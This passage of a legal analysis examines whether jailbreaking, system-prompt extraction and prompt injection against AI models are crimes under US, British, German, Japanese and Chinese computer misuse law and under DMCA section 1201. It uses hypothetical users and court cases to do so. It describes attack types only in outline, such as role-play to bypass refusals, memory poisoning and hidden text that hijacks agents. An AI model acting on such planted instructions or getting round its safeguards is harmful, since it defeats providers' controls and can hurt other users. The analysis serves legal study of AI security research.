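| Direct, only retrieves information | Clear if the attacker had no permission to use the model; uncertain if he had | Very unlikely, because disclosure is not damage |
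| Indirect, only retrieves information | Less likely, because an innocent user does the accessing | Very unlikely, for the same reason |
| Direct, harms the system | Possible if the attacker also obtains information, with the same uncertainty about areas | Likely if it disrupts the service or degrades the model for other people |
| Indirect, harms the system | Uncertain, and may need a new theory of who accessed the model | Possible, but intent and responsibility for the transmission are hard to prove |

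Prosecutors have the clearest case against someone who breaks into a model they have no permission to use. It makes little difference whether that person then uses a jailbreak or asks an ordinary question, because either way they have obtained information from a computer they weren't allowed to access.

Two of the paper's arguments are open to challenge. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that the scope of liability would grow if a model is just a powerful database with no separate areas. It could equally shrink, since no part of the database would be off limits to someone with permission to query all of it. They also suggest that an outsider who extracts private data could be liable under a related provision, 1030(a)(5)(C), for the provider's response costs even if he caused no damage. The provision's current text requires "damage and loss", so costs alone are not enough.

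### When a prompt causes damage

The damage offence does not depend on which areas of a computer the user may access. A paying customer can commit it, just as an intruder can, by sending something that he intends to cause damage and that does.

Courts have interpreted damage broadly when someone interferes with a working system. In *Pulte Homes*, a labour union's campaign reduced a company's ability to send and receive calls and emails. The Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use it. In *United States v. Mitra*, the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose signals stopped the flow of information among public-safety officers.

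Most jailbreaks do nothing comparable, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and the next customer meets the same refusals. A provider could argue that a jailbroken model has lost its "integrity" because it did not follow its instructions. But *Pulte Homes* associates integrity with an uncorrupted condition, and one forbidden answer in one conversation does not corrupt the system.

Siva Kumar and colleagues see a stronger case where the effects last or reach other users. A prompt injection might corrupt the memory that a chatbot keeps between conversations, or disrupt the service for everyone. An attacker might also plant material in web pages that a developer later uses for training. The prosecutor would have to show that the attacker's input caused the damage, which could be difficult because models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't foresee. The prosecutor would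 also have to prove that the attacker intended to cause damage, whereas a typical jailbreaker wants the service to keep working so that he can get an answer.

Users might also have a free-speech defence. In *MBTA v. Anderson*, Massachusetts transit officials tried to use the damage offence against MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The officials argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage their computers. At a hearing in 2008, the judge thought this reading was probably wrong, because "information" appears in the statute beside more technical words such as "code" and "command". The case settled before he could explain his reasoning in an opinion.

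Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that applying the damage offence to a plain-English prompt could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. They acknowledge that a court might instead treat the prompt as functional, as courts sometimes do with computer code. That seems the more natural view, because the prompt's only recipient is a machine, whereas the students' talk had a human audience.

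### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the CFAA in a case about an AI agent, though not a jailbreak. Amazon had sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose AI Assistant can shop on a user's Amazon account, after telling Perplexity that it did not permit this. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4.

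The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant took screenshots on the user's machine and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court held that the Assistant was a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

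ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether that access was authorized. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a refusal is a gate. The decision was also a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances, not a final judgment. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

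Some of the court's reasoning is still relevant to jailbreaks. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court followed *Van Buren* in defining access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. That definition supports the narrower reading, under which a user who only types into the text box has not entered a new system or a new part of one.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was reluctant to adopt a new interpretation that would expose ordinary users to prosecution. A jailbreaker's lawyer could make the same argument, and it is a good one, because scholars who have studied the question closely disagree about how the statute applies to jailbreaking.

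The ruling is less helpful to a user who automates his attempts. If he runs a program that sends thousands of prompts from his own computer, he is probably the person who accesses the model, and he cannot shift responsibility to the program. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), access is always by a person, and the difficulty is working out which person. The program's maker may be safer, but Cooley notes that the result could change if a company had more control over the tool or if its own servers communicated with the target.

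Websites can still use their contracts to regulate access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court's opinion is narrow. In comments on the same post, law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. He asks whether Amazon could now bring computer misuse claims against the users themselves.

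The decision also makes indirect prompt injection harder to prosecute. If an AI agent is its user's tool, the user is the one who accesses the system when hidden text hijacks the agent, but he has not intentionally done anything wrong. The person who planted the text had the intent but may not have accessed the computer. Cornell Policy Review likewise argues that cybercrime law fails to cover indirect prompt injection.

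### How state law can differ

States have their own computer crime laws, which may cover conduct that the federal statute does not. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is a useful example because several large AI companies have their headquarters in the state. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed, and it allows private suits.

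Its definition of access is also wider and, according to SCC Online, includes "causing input to" a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions. Sending a prompt fits those words almost exactly, so a prosecutor or plaintiff would not need to identify an area that the user has entered. They would still have to show that the user acted without permission.

In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the California law can apply to someone who logs in with a valid password and then improperly takes or uses the data. Under *Van Buren*, the same person would probably not commit the federal information offence. California's law also has no $5,000 minimum for private suits. Because it covers causing access as well as accessing, it may apply to someone who plants instructions for another person's AI agent.

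Siva Kumar and colleagues consider the federal and California computer fraud statutes very similar, while McCarthy considers California's broader. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that California's definition of access may be wider, but it reached the same result under both statutes because the user was still the person gaining access.

### The three users under the CFAA

The hobbyist who used role-play to get around a refusal has a good defence, because he had permission to use the model. To convict him, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the refusal showed part of the system was off limits to him, and that the answer was information in that part. He did not damage the system. A private suit would also fail unless the provider could show that the single role-play caused at least $5,000 of qualifying loss.

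A user's legal position changes if the provider bans him and he returns under another name. *Power Ventures* suggests that he would then lack authorization to use the service at all, so even an innocent question could be a violation. He might argue that an automated notice of account closure is less explicit than the cease-and-desist letter in that case, but he could no longer claim that there was no barrier to his access.

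The researcher has the same defence for each of her 500 prompts. Her good intentions add little to it, because the offence requires intentional access, not a harmful motive. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA, but that policy can change and does not prevent a provider from suing.

The larger scale of her testing makes the $5,000 threshold easier to meet. A provider whose engineers spent several days investigating her prompts could easily claim that much in response costs, although the costs matter only if she violated the statute. She would take more risk by testing attacks that overload the service or alter what other users see, since those could count as damage under the statute. Getting the provider's permission before she begins would remove most of the uncertainty. If the provider bans her halfway through,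 finishing the study from a new account could turn a defensible project into unauthorized access.

The seller used stolen keys, so his access was unauthorized, and his profit motive raises the maximum sentence for obtaining information to five years. Two other parts of the CFAA also fit his conduct. Section 1030(a)(6) covers trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud. Section 1030(a)(4) covers using a computer without authorization to commit fraud and obtain something of value, which can be the use of the computer itself if that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year.

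A provider that sued him would have to calculate its loss more carefully. The statute counts lost revenue as a loss when it results from an interruption of service, and his customers' unpaid use may not have interrupted service. The provider could more safely base its claim on the cost of tracing the stolen keys and shutting him out. Microsoft included a CFAA claim in its suit over Storm-2139.

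## Computer misuse law in Britain, Europe, Japan and China

A user who only sends prompts has a fairly good defence under the CFAA because he had permission to use the computer. Hacking laws elsewhere also require a lack of permission, but some also require the offender to have broken through a form of protection. No court in Britain, Germany, Japan or China is known to have decided whether a jailbreak is in itself illegal access, so any answer is an inference from the statutes and rulings about older technology.

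### The common core

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, is the closest thing to an international standard. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States have joined it, but China has not. Article 2 requires each member country to criminalize intentional access to "the whole or any part of a computer system without right". A country may narrow the offence, for example to cases where the offender infringed security measures.

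The convention leaves this choice open because countries disagreed. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, some opposed punishing intrusions that created no danger or even exposed security weaknesses.

The explanatory report also defines access in a way that could help a jailbreaker. Access means entering all or part of a system, and merely sending it an email or a file does not count. A prompt is also a message, though it makes the receiving computer do far more than an email does. Using a system that is free and open to the public is "with right", which should cover a chatbot that needs no account. But conduct can be "without right" because the person lacked contractual authority, so the convention does not stop a country from basing a prosecution on the terms of service.

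The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) is narrower. Article 3 requires member states to criminalize access without right only where the offender infringes a security measure, and it lets them exclude minor cases. Under Recital 17, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only basis for prosecution. Recitals guide how courts read a directive but are not binding. On this approach, the hobbyist would not be criminally liable for breach of contract alone.

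But he has also got past a refusal, which a prosecutor could call a security measure, since the directive does not define that term. The best reply is that a refusal usually doesn't protect what the offence of illegal access is meant to protect. The convention groups illegal access with offences against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computers and data. A password protects all three, whereas a refusal to explain how to build a weapon protects people outside the computer and does not guard any secret of the provider's.

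An instruction not to reveal a system prompt protects a confidential text. Extracting the prompt therefore fits the European offence better than using role-play to get around a refusal, even though most people would think extraction less dangerous.

The directive only sets a minimum, and some member states go further. French law punishes anyone who fraudulently enters or remains in a computer system, even without breaching its security. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a public health agency's internal documents through a search engine, without breaking in. He stayed on the site and copied files after seeing that it had a login page. A French prosecutor might compare an AI's refusal to that login page, since both give the user notice that he isn't supposed to continue.

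Article 4 of the European Union's directive also requires member states to punish people who seriously hinder or interrupt a system, including by "inputting computer data". A prompt is input, but an ordinary jailbreak leaves the service running for everyone.

### Britain: consent to a kind of access

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. A person can commit this offence without breaching security or gaining access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

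Most of this would be easy to prove against the hobbyist. His prompt causes the provider's computer to perform a function. Under section 17, using a program counts as securing access to it, and he uses the provider's software whenever the model answers him. A British prosecutor would therefore have less trouble than an American one with the fact that the answer did not exist until he asked for it. The terms of service and the refusal would help show that he knew the provider objected.

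Consent is the difficult element. Access is unauthorised if the person had no consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered this phrase in 1999, when the United States sought the extradition of a man named Allison. His alleged accomplice, who worked for American Express in Florida, could open any customer's account on her computer but had authority to open only those assigned to her. Prosecutors said she passed on details of other accounts, which the group used to forge cards and withdraw about $1 million. A lower court had reasoned that she was authorised to access data of that general kind. The Lords disagreed, holding that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others, and that permission for one kind of access did not cover another.

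A prosecutor could argue from *Allison* that a provider consents to ordinary questions but not to jailbreaks. The argument is plausible but untested. The employee in *Allison* opened records she had no authority to see, whereas the hobbyist uses the same model before and after the refusal. As an example of different kinds of access, the Lords said that someone with permission to view data may lack permission to copy or alter it. Asking an ordinary question and typing a jailbreak are much more alike than viewing data and copying or altering it. The argument would be stronger if the hobbyist had extracted a system prompt, which resembles a record closed to him.

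Since *Van Buren*, the British offence has been wider than the American one. British courts have convicted police officers under section 1 for looking up records without a policing reason, which is much like what Van Buren did.

Good intentions are no defence either. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal online and then worried that the website was fraudulent. To test it, he added a few characters to the address in his browser to try to reach directories above the public pages. The court fined him £400, with £600 in costs. His case is an uncomfortable precedent for the researcher, because he only sent unusual text to a computer that accepted text from anyone.

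Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or program, and carries up to ten years in prison. Unlike the damage offence in the CFAA, it can apply to someone who was only reckless about causing impairment. The impairment may be temporary. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. His lawyers argued that an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court held that the owner's implied consent did not extend to emails sent to disrupt the system.

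The same reasoning would apply to a tester who sends automated prompts knowing that they might slow the service for others. It is less clear that a single jailbreak impairs a filter. A prosecutor could argue that the user stopped the filter from working in his conversation, but the defence could answer that the program ran as before and misclassified his message.

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make or supply an article, including a program or electronic data, intending it to be used to commit an offence under section 1 or section 3. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used this way. Whether a published collection of jailbreak prompts qualifies depends on whether using them is a crime under either section. Until a court decides that, a researcher who includes such prompts in a paper's appendix cannot be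 sure whether the appendix is a prohibited article.

### Germany: data behind special protection

Germany's main offence is much closer to the directive. Section 202a of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without authorisation, gains access to data that is not intended for them and is specially protected against unauthorised access, by overcoming that protection. The maximum sentence is three years. *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a study by the German parliament's research service, explains each element of the offence. Nearly all of them are hard to apply to a role-play jailbreak.

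The law protects stored data and data in transit. The model's weights are stored data, but the hobbyist never sees them. The answer is new text that the provider's own system generates and sends to him.

Whether data is intended for a person depends on the wishes of whoever has the right to control it. A provider that forbids bomb-making instructions plainly does not want the user to have them. But under German law, someone who has been given control over data does not lose that control merely by using the data in breach of a contract or for the wrong purpose. A paying customer could therefore argue that he was given access to the model and only misused it.

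The protection must be specifically intended to prevent or hinder unauthorised access and must clearly show the owner's interest in secrecy. Most refusals fail this test because they are not meant to keep information secret. Filters that stop a model from repeating personal data or confidential instructions come closer to passing.

Finally, the offender must overcome the protection, which normally takes more than trivial time or technical effort. The research service notes that this requirement keeps petty cases out of the criminal courts. Ignoring organisational rules or registration requirements is not enough.

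In the American debate, Henderson and Lemley call it a stretch to describe prompting as hacking, because it bypasses no code restriction or password. That objection is stronger in Germany than in Britain, because overcoming protection is part of the offence under German law but not British law. A user who removes the safeguards from downloaded weights should also be safe under German law, because weights that a company publishes for anyone to download are intended for whoever downloads them.

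A jailbreaker could not defend himself simply by showing that the safeguard was weak. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from Germany's computing society, explain that protection only has to exist, however easy it was to overcome. They also discuss a programmer who found a serious flaw in software from the company Modern Solution. He had used a password he found in the program itself, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. The Federal Constitutional Court later rejected his complaint.

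Using or trading the means of access can be a separate crime. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code covers people who prepare an offence under section 202a by obtaining or supplying passwords, or programs made for committing such an offence. Petersen and colleagues criticize it for deterring researchers from using ordinary testing tools. Germany's justice ministry (BMJ 2024) accepted in a draft reform that the present law can deter socially desirable security research.

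### A mock trial in Darmstadt

German lawyers have tried to reduce this uncertainty by holding mock trials. Kriegel, Dejam and colleagues describe the second in *Zur Strafbarkeit des Zugriffs auf passwortgeschützte Bilder* (2025). ATHENE, a national centre for cybersecurity research, held it in Darmstadt on August 27, 2025. A practising judge, a prosecutor and two defence lawyers worked through an invented case under the German criminal code. An IT expert advised them, and five extras played the defendants and witnesses.

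In the story, a security researcher's brother is badly injured in an assault. A victims' advice centre photographs his injuries and emails him a password and four links to the pictures. The researcher notices that each link contains the date of the photograph in hexadecimal, a number format programmers use, and that the password is built from the same date. Anyone who spots the pattern can work out other victims' links and passwords.

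He and a colleague check whether this works. They open five sets of photographs and then five more to see how much is exposed. They download everything to a project folder that the rest of their research group can open. The group then sends the centre an encrypted email with advice on fixing the flaw and a screenshot as proof. The centre reports the two researchers to the police.

The judge acquitted them over the brother's photographs because the brother had consented, but found them guilty over the other victims' photographs. He gave them a warning and a suspended fine of €3,000 each, and ordered each to pay €500 to the advice centre within a year. If they do not reoffend during that year, they will not have to pay the fine. A third colleague had been in the room but had not helped, and the court considered that she had committed no offence.

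The court treated both the hard-to-guess links and the password as special protection under section 202a because most people could not get past them, even though an expert easily could. It allowed that a password might be too weak to count if anyone could easily get past it. The researchers' honest motives affected only their sentence. They could not claim to have misunderstood the law, because they had known that the material was sensitive and had not sought legal advice.

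The exercise is limited evidence of what German courts would do. It involved one judge and invented facts, and its verdict is not binding. Part of the case was about a different offence, section 201a, which protects people from the spread of intimate or degrading images. The researchers made their position considerably worse by putting photographs of injured people in a shared folder. The participants also ignored data protection law.

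The most important difference between this case and a jailbreak is that the photographs already existed, belonged to other people and were protected by a password. The verdict therefore has little bearing on a user who persuades a model to write something new. It is more relevant to a researcher who gets a model to reveal another customer's conversation or an operator's secret instructions, because she would be accessing stored data that was not meant for her. A court might not care that the safeguard was weak.

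The court's remark about very weak protection could help amateurs more than experts. A role-play that an amateur could easily think of might not overcome special protection, while an attack that takes professional skill probably would, if the other elements were present. The researcher's expertise would then count against her, as it did against the two defendants in Darmstadt.

### Japan: a lock that checks a code

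Japan's Unauthorized Computer Access Act of 1999 defines protection even more specifically. It applies to computers with an "access control function", which lifts a restriction after checking an identification code such as a password or fingerprint. A person breaks the law by using a network to enter someone else's code, or to enter other information or a command that gets round the restriction. The maximum sentence is three years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million.

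The Act covers "information or a command" that evades a restriction only if the restriction comes from a function that checks codes. A jailbreak closely resembles such a command, but the refusal it evades doesn't involve checking a code. The hobbyist entered his own valid code when he logged in, so on the plain text of the Act he committed no offence by arguing with the model afterwards.

A 2005 ruling makes this a little less certain. The Tokyo District Court convicted a researcher who had obtained a file of personal data by sending altered input to a web form belonging to ACCS, a Japanese copyright association. The form required no password, but the court found illegal access because the administrators normally reached the file through a separate login, and he had bypassed that restriction. He received a suspended sentence of eight months.

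If an operator's staff have to log in to read a system prompt, a prosecutor could argue that a user who extracts it through the chat window has done what the ACCS researcher did. The argument doesn't work for an answer that the model generates on request, since no administrator could have logged in to read it.

Japan's government regards refusals as part of security. The communications ministry (総務省)'s guidelines, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), recommend safety training, system prompts and guardrails as ways to resist improper instructions. A prosecutor could cite such guidelines if the law referred generally to "security measures", but Japan's statute defines the protection it covers so precisely that they are of little use.

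Article 234-2 of Japan's Penal Code may fit better. It carries up to five years in prison and covers a person who obstructs a business by giving its computer false information or an improper command that makes it act contrary to its intended purpose. A jailbreak arguably makes a computer act this way, but the prosecutor must also show that it obstructed the business. One unwanted answer hardly does so, although a campaign that forced a provider to take its service offline might. Japanese convictions of people who used chatbots have rested on other acts, such as making malware.

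### China: intrusion, data and control

China's Criminal Law has broader wording and a higher threshold for prosecution. Article 285 makes it a crime to intrude into computers used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology, regardless of what the intruder does there. For all other computers, the offence requires using intrusion or "other technical means" to obtain data that the system stores, processes or transmits, or to control the system illegally. The maximum sentence is usually three years, or seven in especially serious cases.

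Each of these phrases could cover a jailbreak. A model's answer is data that the system processes, and a carefully built prompt could be a technical means. Someone who hijacks an AI agent with hidden instructions might be said to control it. Chinese prosecutors also interpret intrusion broadly. In a case published as guidance by the country's top prosecution office, an employee lent his login to a former colleague, who downloaded company data to sell. The office treated using an account beyond its authorization as a form of intrusion, a position close to the one the US Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*.

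The offence requires conduct that violates "state provisions", meaning national laws and regulations, so breaching a company's terms would not be enough on its own. The circumstances must also be serious. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, illegal gains of 5,000 yuan (about $700) or losses of 10,000 yuan are enough, and losses include the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. The hobbyist gained nothing and caused no damage, but the researcher might cross the threshold if the provider attributed its repair costs to her.

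Article 286 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who delete, alter or interfere with a computer's functions or data, if the consequences are serious. The usual maximum is five years in prison. Poisoning a chatbot's shared memory could qualify, but a prompt that affects only the user's own conversation probably would not. Police can also detain people for several days, without taking them to court, for intrusions too minor to be crimes.

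On January 31, 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published for comment a draft law on preventing cybercrime that would put more pressure on providers. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that four of the draft's articles deal with AI. Providers would have to detect, block and deal with users who commit crimes through their services, generate malicious code in bulk or behave abnormally in similar ways. They would also have to keep records and report to the police.

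The provisions that 植德律师事务所 quotes place these duties on companies and do not make jailbreaking an offence, but they would still affect users considerably. An American provider can quietly close the account of a researcher who sends 500 bypass attempts. A Chinese provider that classed the same attempts as abnormal behaviour might have to send her logs to the police, and she would then have to explain her research to them.

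### The three users in four countries

The countries differ most over a user who returns after a ban. In Britain he would have no consent to use the service, so section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act probably applies from his first prompt. In Germany, evading a registration rule does not count as overcoming special protection, and opening a new account under a false name may only evade such a rule. In Japan he would be safe if he entered a code that the provider had issued to him, even under an invented name, but not if he borrowed a friend's code. Chinese prosecutors could argue that he had intruded, but they would also have to prove serious circumstances.

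The four countries' laws differ least in how they treat someone who sells access through stolen keys. The keys are other people's credentials, so using them to enter a paid service is ordinary illegal access in all four. Each country also criminalizes supplying passwords or tools for illegal access, so the seller could face charges even if only his customers logged in. German prosecutors could add computer fraud, because he causes a financial loss by using data without authorization.

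The ratings below cover computer misuse law only. "Likely" means that the user has probably committed an offence, whether or not anyone would prosecute.

| Country | Hobbyist who keeps the answer | Researcher who sends 500 prompts | Seller who uses stolen keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Untested: the law requires no breach of security, but he had consent to use the model | Untested: the same doubt about consent, and her motive is no defence | Likely: unauthorised access, and supplying articles for it |
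| Germany | Unlikely: the refusal guards no secret data | Unlikely for ordinary answers; untested if she extracts a system prompt or other people's data | Likely: access to protected data, trading in passwords and computer fraud |
| Japan | Unlikely: the refusal checks no identification code | Unlikely for ordinary answers; untested if she extracts data that staff reach through a login | Likely: entering other people's codes |
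| China | Unlikely: no gain or loss large enough to be serious | Untested: repair costs might count as a serious loss | Likely: intrusion for profit, and supplying tools for it |

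## Whether anti-circumvention law covers AI refusals

Congress wrote section 1201 of the DMCA to stop people from breaking the locks on copyrighted works such as films and software, and most AI refusals don't lock up a copyrighted work. A provider might still be tempted to use the section against a user who caused it no loss, because a plaintiff can ask for a fixed sum for every act of circumvention. Contract claims and private suits under the CFAA, by contrast, depend on how much the provider lost.

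### What section 1201 forbids

The main provision, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. A plaintiff must therefore identify a copyrighted work, a measure that controls access to it, and an act of circumvention.

A measure effectively controls access to a work if its ordinary operation requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Passwords and DVD encryption are standard examples. A person circumvents a measure by descrambling or decrypting the work, or by otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

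Section 1201 covers measures that "effectively" control access to a copyrighted work, but even a weak measure can qualify. In 2000 a federal court in New York applied the section to DVD encryption that a Norwegian teenager had helped to break. A provider would not lose its case merely because its refusals are easy to get around.

Congress also banned supplying tools for getting past access controls and tools for getting past copy controls (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021). The access-control ban covers products and services that are designed mainly for circumvention, marketed for it, or sold with little other commercial use. Congress did not ban the act of getting past a copy control, because unlawful copying is already infringement.

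### Which work would a refusal protect?

An AI service contains several things that copyright might protect, but a refusal restricts access to only some of them.

| Possible work | Does US copyright protect it? | Does a refusal keep the user from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Doubtful, because they may be purely functional | No. Users of a hosted model never receive them, and people who download a model already have them |
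| Software that runs the service | Yes | No. The user is already using it when the model refuses |
| System prompt | Possibly, if it is long and original enough | Yes, if the model withholds it |
| The model's answer | Usually not, unless a human contributed enough to it | Yes, but the answer does not exist until the model writes it |

The hobbyist is trying to get an answer written by a model, and US copyright law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner named a machine as its only author. If anything in the answer is original enough to protect, it may well have come from the hobbyist's own role-play. Any rights that OpenAI has in an output also pass to the user, and he can hardly bypass access controls on a work without the owner's authority if he is the owner.

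Answers that repeat a protected work are harder to classify. For example, a provider may add a filter to stop a model from reciting song lyrics it has memorized. The lyrics are copyrighted, but they usually belong to a songwriter or publisher who may have had no role in adding the filter. The filter also works more like a control on copying than on access. A user who tricks the model into reciting the lyrics might infringe the copyright without violating section 1201.

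The system prompt is the best candidate for a copyrighted work that a refusal protects. Someone wrote it before the user arrived, and the operator may have told the model to keep it secret. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has made a section 1201 claim over the extraction of its prompt. Several pages of original guidance might qualify for copyright, but a two-line instruction to be polite and stick to shopping probably would not.

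### Does a refusal control access?

A general refusal has no equivalent of a key, because the provider doesn't give approved customers a phrase that makes the model answer. The user therefore has nothing to apply "with the authority of the copyright owner" to reach the answer. A provider could argue that the definition also mentions a process and that its filter processes every message. But the filter only screens requests out and has no step that lets an authorized person through.

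Account controls fit the definition better. If a provider verifies security professionals and gives them credentials for a less restricted model, the credentials are a key in the ordinary sense.

The provider also faces the problem that the user already has access to the model. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker used an electronic handshake to block rival toner cartridges. The Sixth Circuit held that the handshake did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. The court compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. A paying customer of an AI service is in a similar position, since the same model answers his permitted questions. Unlike Lexmark's customers, he can't read the code, but a jailbreak doesn't let him read it either.

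### What the robots.txt ruling adds

No court is known to have decided whether an ordinary refusal is a technological measure. The closest recent ruling concerns robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated crawlers should not visit. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI violated section 1201 when its crawler ignored these files.

Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. In the passages that Sookman (2025) quotes, he gives two reasons. First, a robots.txt file does not control access to a page, because a crawler can read the page without applying any information, process or treatment. Second, OpenAI had at most disregarded an instruction, which is not circumvention. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) reports that he compared the file to a sign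 asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about what OpenAI understood robots.txt to mean, how the industry treats it and how OpenAI had changed its crawler. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow the amendment. His refusal suggests that an instruction does not become an access control just because there is a shared expectation that people will obey it.

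This reasoning plainly covers the terms of service, which prohibit jailbreaking but don't prevent it, and it also covers on-screen warnings. It applies less well to refusals. A crawler that ignores robots.txt gets the page, but a user who ignores a refusal still has no answer and has to find another prompt that works. A filter that blocks an answer is therefore more like a barrier than a notice, even if it is easy to bypass.

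The ruling is still useful to a jailbreaker because the judge took the definition of access control literally and asked what a visitor had to apply to get in. Under that approach, a provider would have to explain what an authorized user applies to get past a refusal. But other courts don't have to follow one district judge, and his case did not involve a system that withholds anything.

Goldman (2025), in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, thinks the decision also casts a little doubt on whether robots.txt could be a "gate" under computer fraud law, of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*. If a provider relied only on written rules, a jailbreaker could cite the decision to argue that those rules aren't a gate either.

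AI companies have so far had more reason to argue for a narrow reading of section 1201 than a broad one. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion to dismiss that Ziff Davis had not identified a measure that effectively controls access. A jailbreaker sued by OpenAI under section 1201 could cite the ruling that OpenAI won. Creators have also used the section against AI developers that collect online videos. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) describes a suit against the AI video company Runway with a single claim, under section 1201(a). YouTube creators who had made similar allegations against Meta withdrew their case that month.

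### Must circumvention be linked to infringement?

Most jailbreakers don't copy anything that belongs to the provider. Whether that is a defence depends on a disagreement between two federal appeals courts.

*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) concerned a universal remote control for garage doors. Chamberlain made door openers whose software responded to a changing code, and Skylink sold a remote that opened the doors without that code. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 applies only when the access has a reasonable relationship to a right that copyright protects. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought, and opening a garage door does not infringe copyright.

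The court worried that a manufacturer could add a small program and a simple lock to any product and then outlaw competing accessories. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes such cases over durable goods, which critics saw as attempts to suppress competition.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit disagreed. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard, the game's maker, used software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect the players. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contracts but did not infringe copyright. It still held MDY liable for supplying a circumvention tool, because Congress had created a new right against circumvention that does not depend on infringement. *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright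 Act*, a treatise chapter, likewise treats infringement as unnecessary for a claim under section 1201(a).

The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. *Chamberlain* gives a jailbreaker an excellent defence, but the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent cases, so its view of copyright binds few other courts. The Ninth Circuit's view matters more because its territory includes California, where Anthropic and Google require users to litigate.

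*MDY* also contains the best precedent for a provider that wants to protect a model's answers. The court treated the game as several works. Warden did not control access to the game's code or to its individual pictures and sounds, because players could reach all of these on their own disks. But it did control access to the live experience of play, which the game produced from moment to moment with the help of Blizzard's servers. A company's servers also produce a chatbot's answers as the user goes along.

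The comparison fails on authorship, because Blizzard's artists and writers created the world players saw, while nobody at the provider wrote the hobbyist's answer. Warden also shut a player out of the whole live game, whereas a refusal withholds one answer and the user can still ask for others.

The court's treatment of the code helps people who download open-weight models and remove the refusals through further training. A trained refusal does not stop them from reading or changing the model, so there is no access control to circumvent.

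### The 2024 request for a research exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of works from the ban if the ban is hindering lawful use of them. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, makes recommendations, and the Office must consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to look for bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that his petition would also have covered sharing the findings and techniques. Supporters wanted the exemption to cover research into AI "trustworthiness" more generally. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this included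 research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

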